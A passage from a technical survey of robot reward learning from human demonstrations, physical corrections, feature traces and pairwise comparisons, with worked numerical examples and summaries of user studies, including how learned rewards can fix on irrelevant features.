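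Preferring simple explanations does not rule these pairs out, because describing them takes little more than describing the behaviour itself. Observing the person in more environments does not rule them out either. The per-feature model is a mild case of the same problem. If someone neglects the laptop in every room, watching them in more rooms will not show that they care about it. The learner needs an assumption about the person that does not come from the observations.

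A person may also overlook a whole option instead of a feature. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that believes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer a taste for flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In one of the paper's simulations, on a grid with lava, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so missed a path that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The person instead demonstrated a long route through lava, which badly misled the robot about the reward. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot wrongly thinks they had, and the robot infers the opposite of the true reward rather than just a weight too close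 to zero.

### Finding neglected features by their variance

Merker and colleagues call a feature *underspecified* if the person cares about it but their demonstrations do not convey its importance. Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, looks for such features and asks the person to attend to them. It is based on the idea that people hold a feature steady when they are controlling it and let it vary otherwise.

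The robot first computes each feature's variance across the demonstrations. In five invented demonstrations, the cup's uprightness is 0.95, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.98, and the distance to the laptop is 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. The mean uprightness is 0.96. The squared deviations from it add up to 0.001, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of demonstrations) gives a variance of 0.00025. For the laptop distance, the mean is 0.5, the squared deviations add up to 0.34, and the variance is 0.085.

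These numbers mean little by themselves, because some features vary more than others whatever the person does. The researchers therefore simulated demonstrators for every combination of attended and ignored features, and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator was controlling it and when they were not. These *reference distributions* show how likely an observed variance is under either condition. Suppose they give the cup's variance a likelihood of 8 if the person was attending to the cup and 0.5 if not, and the laptop's variance a likelihood of 0.2 if the person was attending to the laptop and 5 if not. The robot multiplies the likelihoods for every possible set of underspecified features. If all the sets are equally probable beforehand, the result is:

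| Underspecified features | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 3.6% |
| Cup only | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Laptop only | 8 × 5 = 40 | 90.5% |
| Both | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 5.7% |

The robot picks the likeliest set, here the laptop alone. The number of sets doubles with every feature, so eight features already give 256.

This calculation cannot tell a neglected feature from an unimportant one, because the distance to an apple that nobody cares about would vary just as widely as the distance to the laptop. The method therefore has a language model discard features that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task. If a feature remains, the robot names it in a fixed sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests new demonstrations that focus on that feature.

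The learner then fits a single set of weights θ to both batches of demonstrations but uses different coefficients for each. In the original batch, β is low for the laptop and high for everything else, and in the new batch it is the other way round. The request justifies this assumption about attention, which the learner could not infer from behaviour alone. If the person has just agreed to focus on the laptop and the distance to it still varies widely, the learner can attribute the variation to indifference.

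That inference depends on the assumption that people do what the robot asks and no more. Someone who had no view about the laptop might keep away from it because the robot mentioned it, and the robot would learn a preference that its own question had created. Merker and colleagues suggest an extension in which the robot first asks whether the feature matters at all.

### A trial with twelve people

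In simulation, a robot arm learned to carry a cup across a table from 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features, followed by up to five extra demonstrations. Using variance to choose which features the extra demonstrations targeted recovered the true reward faster than choosing at random when any one of the four relevant features was underspecified, and came close to the performance of a version given the right answer. With four irrelevant objects added, it still did at least as well as random targeting. But the method was tested only on simulated people who behaved as it assumes: they ignored neglected features completely (β = 0), and demonstrators of the same kind had produced the reference distributions.

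The researchers then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Each person taught it in three ways, in varying order. In one, the robot only requested demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the movement it currently estimated to be best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each time, the participant gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks, one with the distance to a person underspecified and one with the distance to the laptop underspecified. The learner added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations.

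The quality of the robot's chosen trajectories rose by 0.021 after an explanation, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best available trajectories. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot had shown its movement. The advantage of the explanation was statistically significant, but only about 4% of the scale.

Most of the effect came from how the learner weighted the demonstrations. The learner could assume that the person had focused on a particular feature only in the explanation condition, so it used different coefficients for the old and new batches only in that condition. When the researchers removed this weighting and treated all demonstrations alike, the explanation condition also got worse, by 0.017. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

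The participants' movements suggest why the weighting matters. People who heard an explanation were less careful about the other features. In the task about distance to a person, the spread between participants in their distance from the laptop was more than three times as large as without guidance. A learner that doesn't have information about the request will treat this variation as evidence that the laptop matters less. The average distance from the named object hardly changed. For the person, it was 0.418 after an explanation and 0.412 without guidance. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by identifying which part of each demonstration the learner should rely on.

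The study did not test on people whether the robot can detect neglected features, because the explanation always named the right feature. It also could not test whether the robot can recognise indifference, because everybody had reason to care about every feature. The researchers told participants all four objectives at the start and reminded them before each condition.

### Asking for comparisons instead

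Asking for more demonstrations means relying again on a person who has already struggled to control everything at once. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues instead had the robot show two trajectories and ask which one the person preferred. The robot chooses each pair based on how informative the answer is likely to be, an approach called *active learning*.

Standard active learning starts from the weights inferred from the demonstrations, including the misleading ones. If the person neglected the laptop, the robot starts out fairly confident that the laptop doesn't matter and uses its first questions to correct this. The new method changes the starting beliefs, or *prior*, for each type of feature. For well-taught features, it keeps the estimates from the demonstrations. For underspecified features, it discards the estimates and treats all weights as equally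 plausible. For features that a language model labels irrelevant, it centres the weight on zero, with more confidence the more often the model gave that label in ten tries.

Editing the prior also changes which questions the robot asks. Suppose half of the plausible weights predict a 90% chance that the person will prefer trajectory A, and the other half predict 10%. The person's answer gives the robot about 0.53 bits of information about the weights. If all of the plausible weights predict 90%, the answer gives no information about them, because it can't distinguish between them. When the robot is mainly uncertain about the laptop, the most informative pairs of trajectories differ in their distance from it.

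The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes, trying every combination of one or two underspecified features out of four. On average, the edited prior led to 13.0% higher reward than standard active learning after 5 questions and 11.3% higher after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions in a scene where the robot carries a pointed utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Editing only the irrelevant features helped less, so discarding the misleading estimates produced much of the benefit. But if the robot wrongly classes a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a good estimate and starts at a disadvantage.

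The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on when comparing. The learner then sets β to zero for all other features, which the simulated people did ignore. With one underspecified feature, this helped at first, but performance declined after more questions. The method limits the length of the weight vector to 1, and each answer about the laptop makes the robot surer that the laptop matters. Once the laptop's weight reaches 0.9, the cup's can be at most √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. The person's answers don't show how to balance the cup against the laptop, so the laptop's weight can grow too large. The researchers propose widening the person's focus again as the robot learns, but have not tested when to do so.

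In a user study, another 12 people compared simulated movements on a screen. Each person answered ten questions per task with the standard or the edited prior, and with or without an explanation. Both the edited prior and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions. Each alone helped about equally, and using both helped more than the two separate gains combined. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the average workload rating from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. But participants did not clearly prefer them, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

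These results are stronger than those of the demonstration study, but the trial had some of the same limits. The researchers again told people all the objectives, and they gave the learner the correct division of features into well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant. The flawed demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, so no participant was correcting their own neglect.

The researchers also compared workload ratings with those from people in the earlier study who had heard explanations. Answering questions was far less physically demanding than guiding the arm (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100). The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not significant.

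### When a feature has no room to vary

Both methods treat a feature that varies little across demonstrations as well taught. If the five invented demonstrations also included a person sitting at the far end of the room, at distances of 0.90, 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the variance would be 0.00003, even lower than the cup's. The robot could conclude that the demonstrator deliberately avoided this person, although no path across the table would have brought the arm much closer. Merker and colleagues list features that stay constant during training among the causes of underspecification, but a test for high variance will miss them.

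The reference distributions offer some protection. If the simulated demonstrators work in the same room with the same seating, the distance to the person will barely vary whether or not they attend to it. The two likelihoods will then be about equal, so the variance won't favor either explanation. If the simulations cover more varied situations than the real lesson did, the low variance will seem to show that the real demonstrator attended to the distance. Even with a perfect match, the method has to class the feature as either well taught or underspecified, with no category for "never tested".

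Demonstrations cannot determine the weight of a feature that is the same in every available trajectory, as the maximum entropy example showed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Behaviour cannot reveal a change to the weights when the optimal value has no curvature in the direction of that change. In the maximum entropy model over whole trajectories, this curvature is the variance of the features under the model's distribution over trajectories, which is zero for a feature that never changes.

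*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that even unlimited demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops can leave the weights ambiguous if the environment never produces the necessary feature differences. In a simulated world with lava, two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it, and many comparisons therefore gave no information about the most important feature. In a simpler grid world, a teaching algorithm that picked layouts for the differences they exposed reached zero error on unseen layouts, using about four to seven layouts on average. Feedback spread at random across layouts did worse with the same number of questions. But the algorithm used the true reward to choose what to teach, and a robot learning from a person doesn't know the true reward.

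A feature can also hold steady because the person is controlling a different one. In the coffee simulations, demonstrators who ignored the cup's height above the table sometimes kept it at a good height anyway because they were attending to the other three features. The variance test multiplies the likelihoods as though features varied independently, so it cannot represent this dependence.

Drawing people's attention to a feature can also make them less consistent with one another. In the robot study, the spread between participants in their average distance from the person rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 when the robot named that distance. Some thought the robot was asking them to show a safe working distance, while others thought it wanted them to stay as far away as possible. A learner that pooled their demonstrations and measured the variance could conclude that they had neglected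 the feature the robot had just asked about.

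## What does a correction reveal, and what if no known feature explains it?

A person who sees a robot arm heading over a laptop can push the arm aside. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance. The arm yields like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again on the next trip. In 2017 Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan proposed treating the push as evidence about the person's reward weights instead, and Losey and colleagues later described the method more fully.

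### From a push to new weights

A push acts on the arm at one point of its path, but the features describe whole movements. The robot therefore first estimates the complete movement the person would have preferred:

ξ(corrected) = ξ(planned) + μ A⁻¹ U

Here ξ is a path, a list of arm positions. U is the force of the push at the moment it happened and zero at every other moment. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the force over neighbouring points, so the path bends smoothly and keeps its start and end. μ sets how far the path bends.

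The robot then adds up each feature along both paths. Writing Φ for these totals, it updates the weights by

θ(new) = θ(old) + α × [Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)]

where α is a step size. If a feature is higher on the corrected path, its weight goes up. The rule resembles the maximum entropy gradient, with the corrected path in place of the demonstrations and the planned path in place of the average over all possible paths. Computing that average takes too long while somebody is holding the arm, whereas the robot already has the planned path.

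After each update, the robot replans its whole movement. In one of Losey and colleagues' simulations, a robot using the rule avoided the laptop without help after four corrections. A robot that adopted each corrected path but learned no weights needed more corrections, because each push changed only part of the route.

Ten people then corrected a real robot arm in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it lower and keeping it away from a laptop. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their pushes than when it treated them as disturbances. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the robot that didn't learn, but they did not find it more predictable. The researchers had chosen the goal of each task and shown participants the desired path. Each task also had only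 one unknown weight, so the robot never had to work out which feature a push was about.

A correction also gives little information about how bad the original plan was. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) simulates a robot that may knock over vases, which does mild harm on carpet and severe harm on a hard floor. If a person replaces the robot's action, the robot marks every action in that state except the replacement as unacceptable and assumes the harm is severe. It can distinguish the two floors only if the person also says how bad the harm would be.

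### Updating one feature per push

Pushing an arm with seven joints in just one respect is difficult. Suppose a robot already knows that the cup should stay upright but gives no weight to the laptop. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop, and the wrist turns a little. With feature totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α = 1, the update might look like this:

| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight if all features update | New weight if one feature updates |
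|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Uprightness of cup | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The original rule correctly raises the laptop's weight by 0.4, but it also lowers the cup's weight by 0.2. Five pushes with the same side effect would reduce the cup's weight to zero, and the robot would learn to avoid the laptop but spill the coffee.

In 2018 Bajcsy and colleagues proposed changing only one weight per correction. In principle, the robot predicts how changing each weight alone would shift the features of its best path, then picks the weight whose predicted shift best matches the observed one. That is slow to compute, so they assumed that changing a feature's weight mainly changes that feature. The rule then reduces to updating the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, that feature is the laptop distance, so the cup feature's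 weight stays at 1.0.

The shortcut depends on how engineers scale the features. If the wrist had turned further and uprightness had dropped by 0.5, the robot would have lowered its weight on cup uprightness to 0.5 and learned nothing about the laptop. The assumption behind the shortcut also fails when changing one feature necessarily changes another, for instance if the only way round the laptop brings the arm closer to a person.

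When a simulated person tended to pull the arm towards their own body by accident, the robot needed 3.56 corrections on average with the one-feature rule and 5.24 when it updated every weight. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules did equally well.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, the one-feature rule produced weights significantly closer to the true ones. Its results were surprisingly mixed when only the height was wrong, since it protected the cup's angle better but learned the height significantly worse. One possible reason is that the rule ignored the change in height when a push tilted the cup more than it lowered the arm.

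In both tasks, the one-feature rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported having to undo less. But the rule did not reduce how hard or how long they pushed, and it did not make them feel more successful.

The two-feature result doesn't show that the rule can handle two corrections made at once. The robot applies the rule at every time step, so a person can lower the arm and then level the cup. If someone does both in a single movement, the rule uses only the larger of the two feature changes. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, so they may have separated their corrections to suit it.

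The meaning of a push can also depend on the other pushes in the series. A person might push the arm well clear of a laptop and then nudge it partway back because the first push went too far. A robot that interprets the nudge on its own will conclude that the person wants the arm closer to the laptop. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore presents a method that infers the weights from the whole ordered sequence.

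### When no known feature explains the push

Both update rules assume that the person is correcting a feature on the robot's list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes the arm away from their body, although the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to bring the arm nearer the table, and because height is on the list, the robot learns to carry things lower. Updating one feature at a time does not help, because the feature the person is correcting isn't on the list.

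Their remedy is based on effort. If people push efficiently, someone who wants the arm lower will push it down. A sideways push that lowers the arm slightly is a wasteful way to lower it, so the person probably wanted something else. The robot calculates the gentlest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

β = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

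Here k is the number of joints the person can act on, and ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push. Suppose k is 7 and the actual push has a squared size of 10. If the gentlest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, β is 7 / (2 × 1) = 3.5, and the push changed the known features efficiently. If the gentlest equivalent push has a squared size of only 2, β is 7 / (2 × 8), or about 0.44.

This β is the rationality coefficient again, but the robot now estimates it for each push and uses it to measure confidence in its own features. To interpret the estimates, the researchers collected pushes from 12 people who had been asked to change a particular feature, then computed β with and without that feature on the robot's list. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot knew the feature, and close to zero when it did not. Even pushes about missing features noticeably changed the known features,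 so a robot that learned from all pushes alike would have learned the wrong things.

From these samples the robot can estimate the probability that a new push concerns a known feature. The update becomes

θ(new) = θ(old) + α × w × [Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)]

where w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with that probability. At w = 1 this is the original rule, and at w = 0 the weights stay as they are.

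In a user study with 12 participants, the cup was either too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot either had or lacked the feature needed to represent the problem. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot's movements stayed significantly closer to the desired ones than those of a robot that always learned at full strength. When the feature was present, the two robots did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot. But caution only keeps the robot from getting worse. The robot still cannot identify the reason for the push, so it will make the same mistake on the next trip.

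Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over the weights and β. High values of β become more probable if some set of weights explains the person's behaviour well, and low values become more probable if no set does.

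For example, suppose a robot's only feature is distance from the laptop, and a person chooses four times between a near and a far path. They take each path twice because they are avoiding a plant. If the person wanted to stay far from the laptop and had an 88% chance of taking the far path each time, the probability of this sequence would be 0.88² × 0.12², or about 0.011. It would be the same if they wanted to stay near the laptop and were equally consistent. If β is zero, both paths are equally likely and the probability is 0.5⁴, or about 0.063. The robot should therefore become less confident that the person wants to be either far from the laptop or near it.

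Low confidence does not prove that a feature is missing. A person may push inefficiently because they are clumsy, or make choices that look random because they neglect a feature already on the list. Bobu and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a robot explains a person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong features and treats the remaining mismatch as noise. A longer list can make a missing feature harder to detect because it gives the robot more ways to fit any single correction. Bobu and colleagues see no solution except collecting more varied input until no single set of weights fits all of it.

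### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) separates learning a missing feature from learning how much it matters. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach only that feature. The robot could instead ask for full demonstrations and train a neural network to compute the reward directly from the positions of its joints and the surrounding objects, but the network would then have to learn both the feature and its importance from the same data.

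The person teaches the feature with *feature traces*. To teach closeness to a laptop, they place the robot's hand above it and move the hand steadily away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in different directions and from different heights. The feature's value should fall throughout each trace, from near 1 at the start to near 0 at the end. The person doesn't have to give any of the values in between.

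A network learns the feature from this ordering. For any two states on a trace, training raises the probability that the earlier one has more of the feature. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this probability, with the feature's value in place of the reward, so the method tolerates an occasional movement in the wrong direction. Traces averaged 39 states in the experiments with the physical arm. One trace of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, and ten give 7,410.

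The ordering alone would allow one trace to run from 0.9 to 0.6 and another from 0.4 to 0.1, so the researchers also train the network to treat the starts of all traces as equal to one another, and the ends too. With ten traces, this adds 90 pairs. If a person cannot begin where the feature is strongest or end where it is absent, they can rate the endpoints from 0 to 10 instead.

The robot adds the trained network to its list of features with a weight of zero, then uses the earlier push it could not explain to adjust that weight. Traces alone cannot set the weight because they show how the feature varies but not whether the person wants more or less of it. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore class them as purely supplementary feedback.

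The main comparison used a real robot arm with seven joints and three tasks. In each task the robot knew two features, one of which had no weight in the true reward, and lacked a third. The missing feature was closeness to a laptop, distance from the table or closeness to a person, depending on the task. The new method received up to ten traces from an expert. A deep version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning received up to ten full demonstrations and the same known features. The demonstrations averaged 61 states each, so the deep inverse reinforcement learning method had more data points than the new one.

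The researchers compared the learned rewards with the true reward at 10,000 randomly sampled arm positions, many of them far from the expert's demonstrations. The rewards learned through traces were closer to the true reward in all three tasks and with every amount of data (p < 0.0001). They improved steadily with more traces, while the deep method's rewards showed no such trend and varied much more with the choice of demonstrations. Movements planned with the trace-based rewards also scored better under the true reward across 100 new pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001).

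The test used small networks trained from scratch in 2021, so it doesn't show how much worse demonstrations would do today. Traces may have done better because they begin right above the laptop, while a good demonstration stays away from it and so contains little information about what happens near it. The expert also knew which feature was missing and could choose traces to cover it, whereas the deep method had to discover it.

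Even with expert teaching, networks trained on the full raw description of the scene, 27 position values plus the orientation of the robot's hand, picked up accidental correlations between position and orientation. The researchers therefore gave each network only the kind of input its feature required. This meant someone still had to tell the robot, for example, that closeness to a laptop depends on position. The hardest of the six features they tested penalised passing between two objects, and the network learned only a rough outline of it.

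Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out using the real arm. Each gave ten traces per feature by dragging the simulated arm with a cursor. Their features had far smaller errors than untrained networks. The errors were not significantly larger than those of expert-taught features (p = 0.096), though the researchers expect some gap. Rewards built on the participants' features were also more accurate than those the deep method learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001).

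All the participants had technical backgrounds, and an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. The researchers also told participants which feature to teach. In real use, people would have to identify for themselves why they pushed the arm. That is easy if the reason is the laptop, but if the movement felt uncomfortable, they may not know where to begin a trace.

In a longer version of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the process can start without a failed correction. The person first teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates the task so that the robot can learn how to combine the features.

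### Learning features from judgements of similarity

People who cannot name or isolate what matters to them may still recognise when two behaviours are alike in those respects. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most similar. If two trajectories keep the cup low and far from the laptop, the person may pair them even though the arm takes very different routes.

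A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. Training places the two similar trajectories, P₁ and P₂, closer to each other than to the odd one out, N:

loss = max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + m, 0)

Here d is the squared distance between two lists, and m is a margin. Suppose m = 1 and d is 0.5 for the similar pair, P₁ and P₂. If d between P₁ and N is 2, the expression inside the brackets is negative, so the loss is zero and nothing changes. If it is 1, the loss is 0.5, and training pulls the pair together and pushes N away. The researchers add the same term with P₁ and P₂ swapped. Afterwards the robot learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons, using the short list in place of the raw trajectory.

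With the simulated robot arm, a trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers, but only four features affected the reward. Rewards generalised better when they were built on representations learned from similarity judgements than on representations learned without human input or from comparisons about whole tasks. With real people, the improvement was much smaller but still significant. The researchers attribute the smaller improvement partly to the difficulty of judging robot movements on a screen.

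Some participants also struggled to weigh the features against each other. This is a deeper problem because the method is supposed to learn what people notice separately from what they prefer, and how they weigh features can depend on their preferences. Suppose trip A passes close to the laptop with the cup level, trip B passes close with the cup tilted, and trip C stays far away with the cup level. A resembles B in distance and C in the angle of the cup. Someone who cares mostly about spills will pair A with C, while someone who cares mostly about the laptop will pair A with B. The numbers the method produces also have no names, so the robot cannot tell the person which feature it has learned.

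### When importance depends on the situation

Even with a complete list of features, a robot can learn the wrong behavior if it gives each feature a fixed weight. For example, distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is cold. After a person corrects the robot beside a hot stove, it may take needless detours around a cold one, and the person's next correction would seem to contradict the first.

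Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the weight fixed and let the situation change the feature's value. They call the result a *calibrated feature*. Suppose the weight on distance from the stove is 1, and two paths have distances of 0.2 and 0.8. With the raw feature, the second path always scores 0.6 more. A calibrated feature could keep that difference when the stove is hot and map both values to 1 when it is cold, so that the two paths score the same.

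To teach such a feature, a person compares two states and says in which one the robot respects that feature better, or that the two are equal. For example, the robot respects "distance from the laptop" better with an empty cup near the laptop than with a full cup in the same place. If the stove is off in both states, the right answer for "distance from the stove" is "equal", however far away the arm is. A network learns the calibrated feature from these answers, again using the Bradley-Terry formula. The robot doesn't need to be told beforehand which part of the scene matters, such as the stove's heat or the fullness of the cup.

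The researchers tested this on simulated tasks with three features each. The alternative methods learned a shared representation from comparisons based on one or more invented sets of preferences. Every method used the same number of questions to learn its representation, then learned a new person's reward from further comparisons. When the situation affected only one feature and the robot had only 5 to 10 of these further comparisons, the calibrated method predicted choices up to 15% better than the best alternative. It also reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many comparisons. But the researchers specified which feature was affected, and the calibrated method could use all 100 preliminary questions on it. Its advantage was smaller when the situation affected all three features.

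The method had the most trouble with the cold stove, the case that motivated it. With randomly chosen questions, the network often failed to learn that distance makes no difference when the stove is off or the cup is empty. States with a completely cold stove are a tiny fraction of all possible states, so random questions rarely include them.

Twelve people also taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness and a stove's heat should affect the distances it keeps. The researchers used a few fixed levels of heat and sharpness for these participants, and the problem with irrelevant features did not appear. Participants judged pictures of what the robot had learned rather than its movements. They rated the calibrated features as significantly closer to their preferences than the raw ones, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions per feature.

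The participants also disagreed about how the situation should matter. For distance from a person, six of the 12 wanted roughly the same pattern, and the other six described five different ones. For the stove, seven agreed and five had patterns of their own. If a manufacturer installed one version for everybody, it would not suit all of them.

Changing the objects causes a related difficulty. A robot that has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop may have learned "avoid laptops" when the person meant "keep liquids away from things that water would damage". Both readings fit the demonstrations, but only the second would also keep coffee away from a phone. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to choose between such readings. The model receives the person's demonstrations along with movements the person did not prefer, such as the shortest path, and describes the intention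 that would explain the difference. It then determines whether each new object plays the same role as one in the demonstrations. If so, the robot applies the reward it already has, as though the phone were the laptop. Otherwise, it treats the object as a distraction.

In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this method predicted which of two movements a person would prefer. It was more accurate than matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their descriptions, and than a language model that had not been given the inferred intention. It improved on the next best method by 7% in tasks about spills and by 20% in tasks about packing a bag or filling a drawer. Matching by appearance or description tended to wrongly pair a paintbrush with a broomstick or a toothbrush, while the intention "pack art supplies" correctly linked the paintbrush to modelling clay.

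A person who packs a paintbrush might want all art supplies packed or only those for painting, and the demonstration fits both intentions. Amin and colleagues report that the language model's choice between broad and narrow intentions can be unpredictable, and the robot has no measure of confidence it could use to decide when to ask. The method used GPT-4o, and newer language models may guess intentions better, but the demonstration would still be ambiguous.

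## Why are comparisons between behaviours ambiguous, and do stated reasons help?

Someone who finds it hard to guide or push a robot arm can usually still say which of two movements is better. But a comparison has only two possible answers, so each answer carries at most one bit of information, as Hwang and colleagues point out. Ten error-free answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. If every question halves the remaining possibilities, that is just enough to identify which of ten features matter, but not to estimate how much they matter.

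Real answers carry less than one bit of information because people sometimes pick the worse movement. Suppose the robot starts by giving two movements equal odds of being better. If the person picks the better one 88% of the time, each answer carries about 0.47 bits. If they pick it 62% of the time, each answer gives about 0.04 bits, so the robot needs more than twenty answers to collect one bit.

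### Many weights fit the same answer

In the first worked example of a comparison, the choice between A = (2, 0) and B = (1, 1) depended only on θ₁ − θ₂. A person with weights (0.75, 0.25) therefore picks A exactly as often as a person with weights (1, 0.5), which is 62% of the time at β = 1.

These two people would disagree if they had to choose between one unit of the first feature and two and a half units of the second. The first person values these options at 1 and 1.25 and leans towards the second, while the other values them at 0.75 and 0.625 and leans towards the first. A learner that chooses its questions actively, as in the work of Merker and colleagues, would look for a pair like this one. But if two features rise and fall together in every behaviour the learner can show, no question will separate their effects on a person's choices.

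### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied what agents do with a reward learned from such data. The simulated tasks were an arm with two joints reaching for a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. The trajectories came from a well-trained agent that sometimes took random actions, and 324 of them gave 52,326 pairs. A program labelled the pairs without error, using a known true reward. A neural network learned a reward from the labelled pairs, and a new agent then trained on that reward.

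The network's input contained everything that determined the true reward, plus features that had no effect on it. For the reaching arm, the irrelevant features were the angles and speeds of the joints and the coordinates of the target. For the scratching robot, they included the positions of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Agent's success with learned reward | Agent's success with true reward |
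|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failing agents scored higher on the learned rewards than the successful ones did, so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain these failures. In the feeding task, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 277 on it, while the agent trained on the true reward scored 124.

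The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, faster joints went with slightly higher reward, so the network learned to reward speed a little. This hardly mattered for ordinary trajectories. But a spinning arm reaches much higher speeds, and the small bonus adds up to more than the reward for reaching the target. When the researchers removed irrelevant features from the input, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed.

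The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Most of its training trajectories approached from the front, where moving forward brings the spoon closer to the mouth. The network had learned to reward forward movement instead of closeness. Removing irrelevant features did not help, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant and the network had used it incorrectly.

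Testing on new comparisons could not reveal either mistake, because they involved the same kinds of trajectories as the training data. In one test with noisy labels, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

More data helped in some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326. Success at scratching stayed close to zero even with the extra data, but it improved greatly when the researchers added a feature recording whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement. In a simulated running task, the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was among the inputs, and the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward. So comparisons can be enough when the relevant feature is simple and already among the inputs.

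In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues tested whether feedback on the agent's new behaviour would correct the errors. They added comparisons involving the agent's latest trajectories over 50 rounds of retraining, but performance remained poor.

Choosing informative pairs from recorded behaviour does not reliably remove the ambiguity either. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces small grid worlds with misleading features. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents always walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, so a reward model may favour standing still anywhere.

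The researchers compared two standard ways of choosing informative pairs with ordinary preference learning. Both often learned to reward the misleading feature, and their results were often statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary method's. The researchers' own method places each new trajectory in a ranked list, so a few answers imply how it compares with everything already on the list. This method did better on average. In a world with lava, agents' average return was 17.7 with it and 8.7 with ordinary preference learning. But each method had only five runs, and the statistical evidence was weak. A wrong answer could also put a trajectory in the wrong place on the list, creating many false comparisons.

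### Asking which feature decided the choice

A person who has just compared two movements often knows more than which one they prefer. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question after each comparison: which feature was most responsible for the preference? For features with positive weights, their model of the answer is

P(person names feature i) ∝ exp(β θᵢ × |Φᵢ(A) − Φᵢ(B)|)

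where Φᵢ is the total of feature i along a trajectory. People are likely to name a feature if it matters to them and differs a lot between the two options. The β for this question is separate from the one for the comparison.

Suppose A = (2, 1) and B = (1, 0), so that A is better on both features. A person with weights (1, 0.5) and a person with weights (0.5, 1) both gain 1.5 from choosing A, and with β = 1 both choose it 82% of the time, so the comparison cannot distinguish them. Their answers to the follow-up question differ, because the first person names the first feature 62% of the time and the second person names it 38% of the time.

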